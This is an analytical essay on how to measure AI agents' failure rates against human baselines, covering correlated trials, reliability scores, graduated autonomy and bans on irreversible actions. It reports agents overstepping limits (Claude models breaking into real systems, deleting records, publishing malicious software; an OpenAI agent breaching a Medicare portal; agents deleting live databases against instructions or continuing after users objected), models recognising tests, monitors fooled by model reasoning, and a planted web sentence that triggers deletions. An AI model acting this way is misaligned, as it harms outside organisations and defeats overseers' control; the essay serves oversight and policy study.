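Researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring how well agents perform. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent. Some of the evaluations it surveys count correct tool calls, in which the agent uses another program, while others count finished tasks or whole episodes. The choice of unit can change the result a great deal. An agent that gets 99.9% of its tool calls right makes at least one mistake in about 10% of tasks that take 100 calls each.

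Finished jobs are usually the best unit for comparing agents with people, because people do them too and a developer can't improve the rate by dividing the work into smaller steps. But the jobs have to be equally hard. A company that gives the agent routine updates and leaves risky repairs to engineers will make the agent look safer than it is, much as Koopman and Widen's imaginary carmaker did by driving only on empty streets in good weather.

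### Which worker is the baseline?

The engineers' rate of 1 in 10,000 also depends on how they work. Suppose automatic checks would halve their rate to 1 in 20,000. If the company gave those checks only to the agent, they would be a risk subsidy, like the automated car's better brakes. The agent is 80% safer than engineers without the checks, but 60% safer than engineers who have them.

The realistic alternative to an agent is often a person who uses AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) cites clinical research in which doctors' diagnostic error rate fell from 22% to 12% when they had AI support. A system that diagnosed patients by itself with a 15% error rate would make about a third fewer errors than the unaided doctors but a quarter more than the doctors with AI. A regulator who used the unaided doctors as the baseline would permit the system, even though doctors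 with AI would be safer.

Companies that run computer systems can often measure their engineers' failure rate as a baseline, because their logs record who made each change and what broke afterwards. They need to do this before the agent takes over. Once engineers stop making routine changes, nobody can measure how often they would have failed, and those who could still do the work may be out of practice.

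### How much is a clean test worth?

If the agent made 30,000 changes without an outage, that would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 changes, because the number of failure-free trials required is about 3 divided by the failure rate being tested. At a million changes a month, the agent could finish these trials in a day, while the equivalent test for cars takes years.

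However, the rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose that testers run them in 30 groups of 1,000, with each group on a copy of one company's systems. If an unusual setting confuses the agent once, it will probably confuse the agent again in the same group. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results in the same group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m trials in each group, n trials are worth about:

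n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.05, the 30,000 trials are worth:

30,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 590

If none of the 590 trials fails, that shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 200. The formula comes from survey sampling and is rough for failures this rare. A more detailed model, in which each group has its own failure rate, raises the effective number of trials to about 2,300, still less than a tenth of what the test requires.

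Running more trials on the same 30 systems hardly helps, because under the formula they can never count as more than 600 independent trials (30 ÷ 0.05). Spreading the same 30,000 trials over 3,000 companies' systems, with ten on each, would make them count as about 20,700.

Tests of recent agents suggest that failures cluster in some ways but not others. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace and found that each model had a characteristic way of failing, and that failures also depended on the kind of work. A thousand trials of one model on one kind of work may therefore keep testing the same weakness. But an agent that missed one task usually found others the same day, as happened with 732 of the 907 missed tasks.

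Errors also persist within a run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer could recover from their own earlier mistakes. GPT 5.5 recovered in 15 of 69 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 33 of 139. They did worse when the test began deeper into the faulty run. Opus 4.8 recovered in 15 of 51 cases at the earliest starting point and in none of 7 at the latest. Twenty wrong changes in one run may therefore all come from one mistake.

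### Attackers and agents that recognise tests

Attackers can make a low failure rate meaningless. Suppose a certain sentence on a web page makes the agent delete files, and one in 10 million ordinary pages contains it. Ordinary testing would almost never find the weakness, but an attacker who found it could put the sentence on a thousand pages the next day. People fall for tricks too, but a fraudster has to deceive each employee separately, and one of them may warn the others. A trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on every copy. A regulator therefore also needs to know how long skilled testers take to find such a weakness and how much damage the agent could do before anyone stopped it.

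An agent might also behave differently when tested. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. If the agent causes an outage once in 50,000 changes during tests but once in 5,000 in real use, it causes outages twice as often as the engineers do.

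### When Claude models broke into real systems

Several incidents in 2026 are evidence of whether agents fail in the same ways people do. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told to find hidden information on a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access.

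- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
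- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the exercise.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on those statements. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not stop the model until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It has agreed to an independent investigation by the research organisation METR.

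A professional human tester might also attack the wrong company because of a shared name, or explain away warning signs to finish a job. A fair comparison would give human testers the same faulty instructions, which did not define the systems they were allowed to attack. But copies of a model are more likely than different people to repeat the same mistake. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one exercise. Because of this kind of clustering, 30,000 trials can provide only as much information as 590 independent ones.

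The failure rate depends almost entirely on what counts as exposure:

| Exposure | Rate of harmful runs |
| --- | --- |
| All 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 1 in 69 million |
| About 141,000 security tests in which internet access seemed possible | 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in a simulated version of its own incident | About 4 in 5 |

The second row leaves out the Opus 4.6 run, which Anthropic found later in a different set of transcripts. A company could cite the first figure to argue that its models are safer than any human workforce, but many of the transcripts behind that figure probably gave the model no chance to harm an outsider. The last figure would disqualify any human applicant, and it is the most relevant one for an employer who might put the agent in a similar situation. The first is more useful for estimating how often such situations arise.

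Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in the simulation about 30% of the time. Under a rule that compared each model with its predecessor, this would count as an improvement of more than 60%, but all three models would fail any sensible fixed limit. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Their rate outside simulations could be lower, so recognising a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

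Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

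A human analyst who cannot find a spending figure will almost never break into a government computer to get it, so comparing agents with people seems to set a very strict standard here. Marginal risk measures how much a model helps an attacker, so it is not a useful substitute in this case, where no one had asked for an attack.

Even so, the agents might pass a per-task comparison with humans. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of training and test runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that by October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. If the review covered 2 billion runs, that is roughly one organisation for every 20 million runs, and human analysts might not do much better. But an employer whose staff had broken into 100 organisations could hardly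 defend itself by citing the number of tasks they had completed without incident. As in the outage example, the agents ran so often that even a very low incident rate produced many victims.

The true number may also be higher, because these harms are easy to miss. OpenAI took almost two months to record the breach, then waited another month before emailing the Australian agency's public address for security tips. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have been discovered without that email. Someone usually notices a car crash, but the owner of a computer system may never learn that an agent has been inside it, so a low incident count could mean either that agents are safe or that nobody has looked for breaches.

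Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome one. The law should also require companies to report how much their agents do. Otherwise regulators won't be able to calculate incident rates, just as they can't calculate crash rates for robotaxi companies that report crashes but not miles.

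### Measuring the person and the agent together

Some researchers think that the agent alone is the wrong thing to test. Radpour criticises a test of laboratory safety whose creators judged current AI models unsafe because they could not identify more than 70% of hazards, which is an absolute standard. Radpour argues that a model that misses 3 hazards in 10 can still help a scientist who misses 2 in 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard in only 6% of cases:

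0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

These accuracies are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. If the model misses 60% of the hazards that the scientist misses, together they miss 12%. The scientist may also pay less attention because the model is there. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair is still safer than the scientist was alone unless the scientist's own detection rate falls from 80% to below about 33%. If the model misses 60% of what the scientist misses, that threshold rises to about 67%.

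The argument is much weaker for an agent that acts, because the agent creates hazards of its own that the person has to catch. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who caught whose errors when a person worked with a team of agents at a research facility. The person detected 12% of the agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. Human checking was still useful, because people often noticed results that made no scientific sense, while agents found faults in code and logs.

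Using one AI system to check another can fail because the two make related mistakes. New monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did much better.

If engineers spent one minute checking each of the agent's million changes a month, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or more than 100 full-time staff. The company would probably check only a small share. Radpour is right that regulators should test the whole arrangement, but with only as much human checking as the company will actually pay for.

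### Reliability scores

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve measures of how dependably an agent works. They cover whether the agent gets the same result each time, still works after small changes to its instructions or tools, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does fail. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on the same tasks. Over that period, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

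One of the measures shows why accuracy is not enough. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts at every task scores 0.64 for consistency, while one that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. Both are equally accurate, but a company can avoid giving the second agent the tasks it always fails. That agent's failures would also be easier to find in advance, if the test included those tasks.

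Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They treat it as a hard constraint, which is close to an absolute standard, although they don't set a number for it. To get their safety score, they multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are, then subtract the result from 1. Minor violations have a weight of 0.25 and the worst have a weight of 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks and an agent that commits one of the worst in 1% both score 0.99. Deleting a company's records can easily be more than four times as bad as a minor slip, so a regulator would need a much wider scale or a separate limit on the worst failures.

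The tests are also far too small to confirm a strict limit. The customer-service test has 26 tasks, so five attempts at each make 130. Even if an agent broke no rules and the attempts were independent, its true rate of breaking them could be as high as 1 in 43. Scores like these can show that an agent is not ready, but not that it fails less than once in 10,000 changes.

Rabanser and colleagues also want the requirements to become stricter as agents become more autonomous. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but it may be unacceptable if nobody does.

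### Letting agents earn autonomy

Many developers and governments favour giving an agent more freedom as its record improves. The agent in the outage example might begin by proposing changes for engineers to approve. It could then make easily undone changes by itself, and later riskier ones. Utah's prescription pilot works like this. A regulator could set the size of each step with the same arithmetic as for a growing fleet of cars.

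Agents suit this approach better than cars in some ways. They build up experience quickly, and a company can take away one power, such as access to customer records, while leaving the rest. But a good record under supervision may not predict how an agent behaves without it, especially if the agent can tell when it is being supervised. Supervision may also get worse as the record grows, because people who have approved hundreds of good changes tend to stop reading new ones. Of 10,000 approved changes, someone might have actually checked only 1,000.

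An agent's record with one power is also weak evidence of how it will handle another. Reading a million files without trouble doesn't show whether an agent can safely delete them. The company should therefore grant each power only after the agent has shown it can use that power safely, and check again when a new model replaces the old one.

A company needs to be able to cut off an agent's access without the agent's cooperation, because telling it to stop may not be enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) studied incidents in which people failed to correct an agent's mistake or recover from it. Among agents with less autonomy, the most common failure of intervention, in 25 of 42 cases, was that the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected.

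The rules also have to apply before release. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during training or testing, so a rule that applied only once customers had the agent would have covered none of them.

### Banning irreversible actions

A stricter approach is to forbid some actions however good the agent's record is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a coding agent that, during a routine task, deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a supervisor to step in. The agent's access key was meant for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletion.

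Telling an agent not to do something is not enough to prevent it. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. To prevent this, the company has to set up the agent's account so that it can't delete the database. The rule is then easy to enforce, because an auditor can check the account's permissions without running 30,000 trials.

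A restriction of this kind would have prevented the worst incidents of 2026. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives its agents stored copies of web pages instead, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). But many agents are useful only if they can reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

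It is also hard to list every irreversible action. A company can restore a deleted file if it has a backup, but it cannot take back a leaked medical record. Emails and payments are often hard to reverse too, and banning them all would rule out much of what people want agents for.

Banning the agent from making irreversible changes can even increase the number of failures. Suppose 10,000 of its million monthly changes are irreversible, and it causes 0.2 outages a month when it makes them, while engineers making the same changes would cause one. The ban is then worse by the comparative standard, because these changes would cause five times as many outages.

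The ban makes more sense if the company is unsure of the agent's failure rate. Suppose there is a small chance that a hidden fault makes the agent fail once in 500 irreversible changes, which would mean 20 outages a month. If that chance is above about 4%, the engineers are the safer choice. Better evidence could bring the chance below 4%, so the case for the ban weakens as the company learns more about the agent.

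Sometimes the company can avoid the choice by making the action reversible. If every deletion takes effect only after 24 hours, engineers have a day to notice a mistake, and the agent can keep doing the work it fails at less often than they do. A delay doesn't help with urgent repairs, and it works only if the agent can't shorten it.
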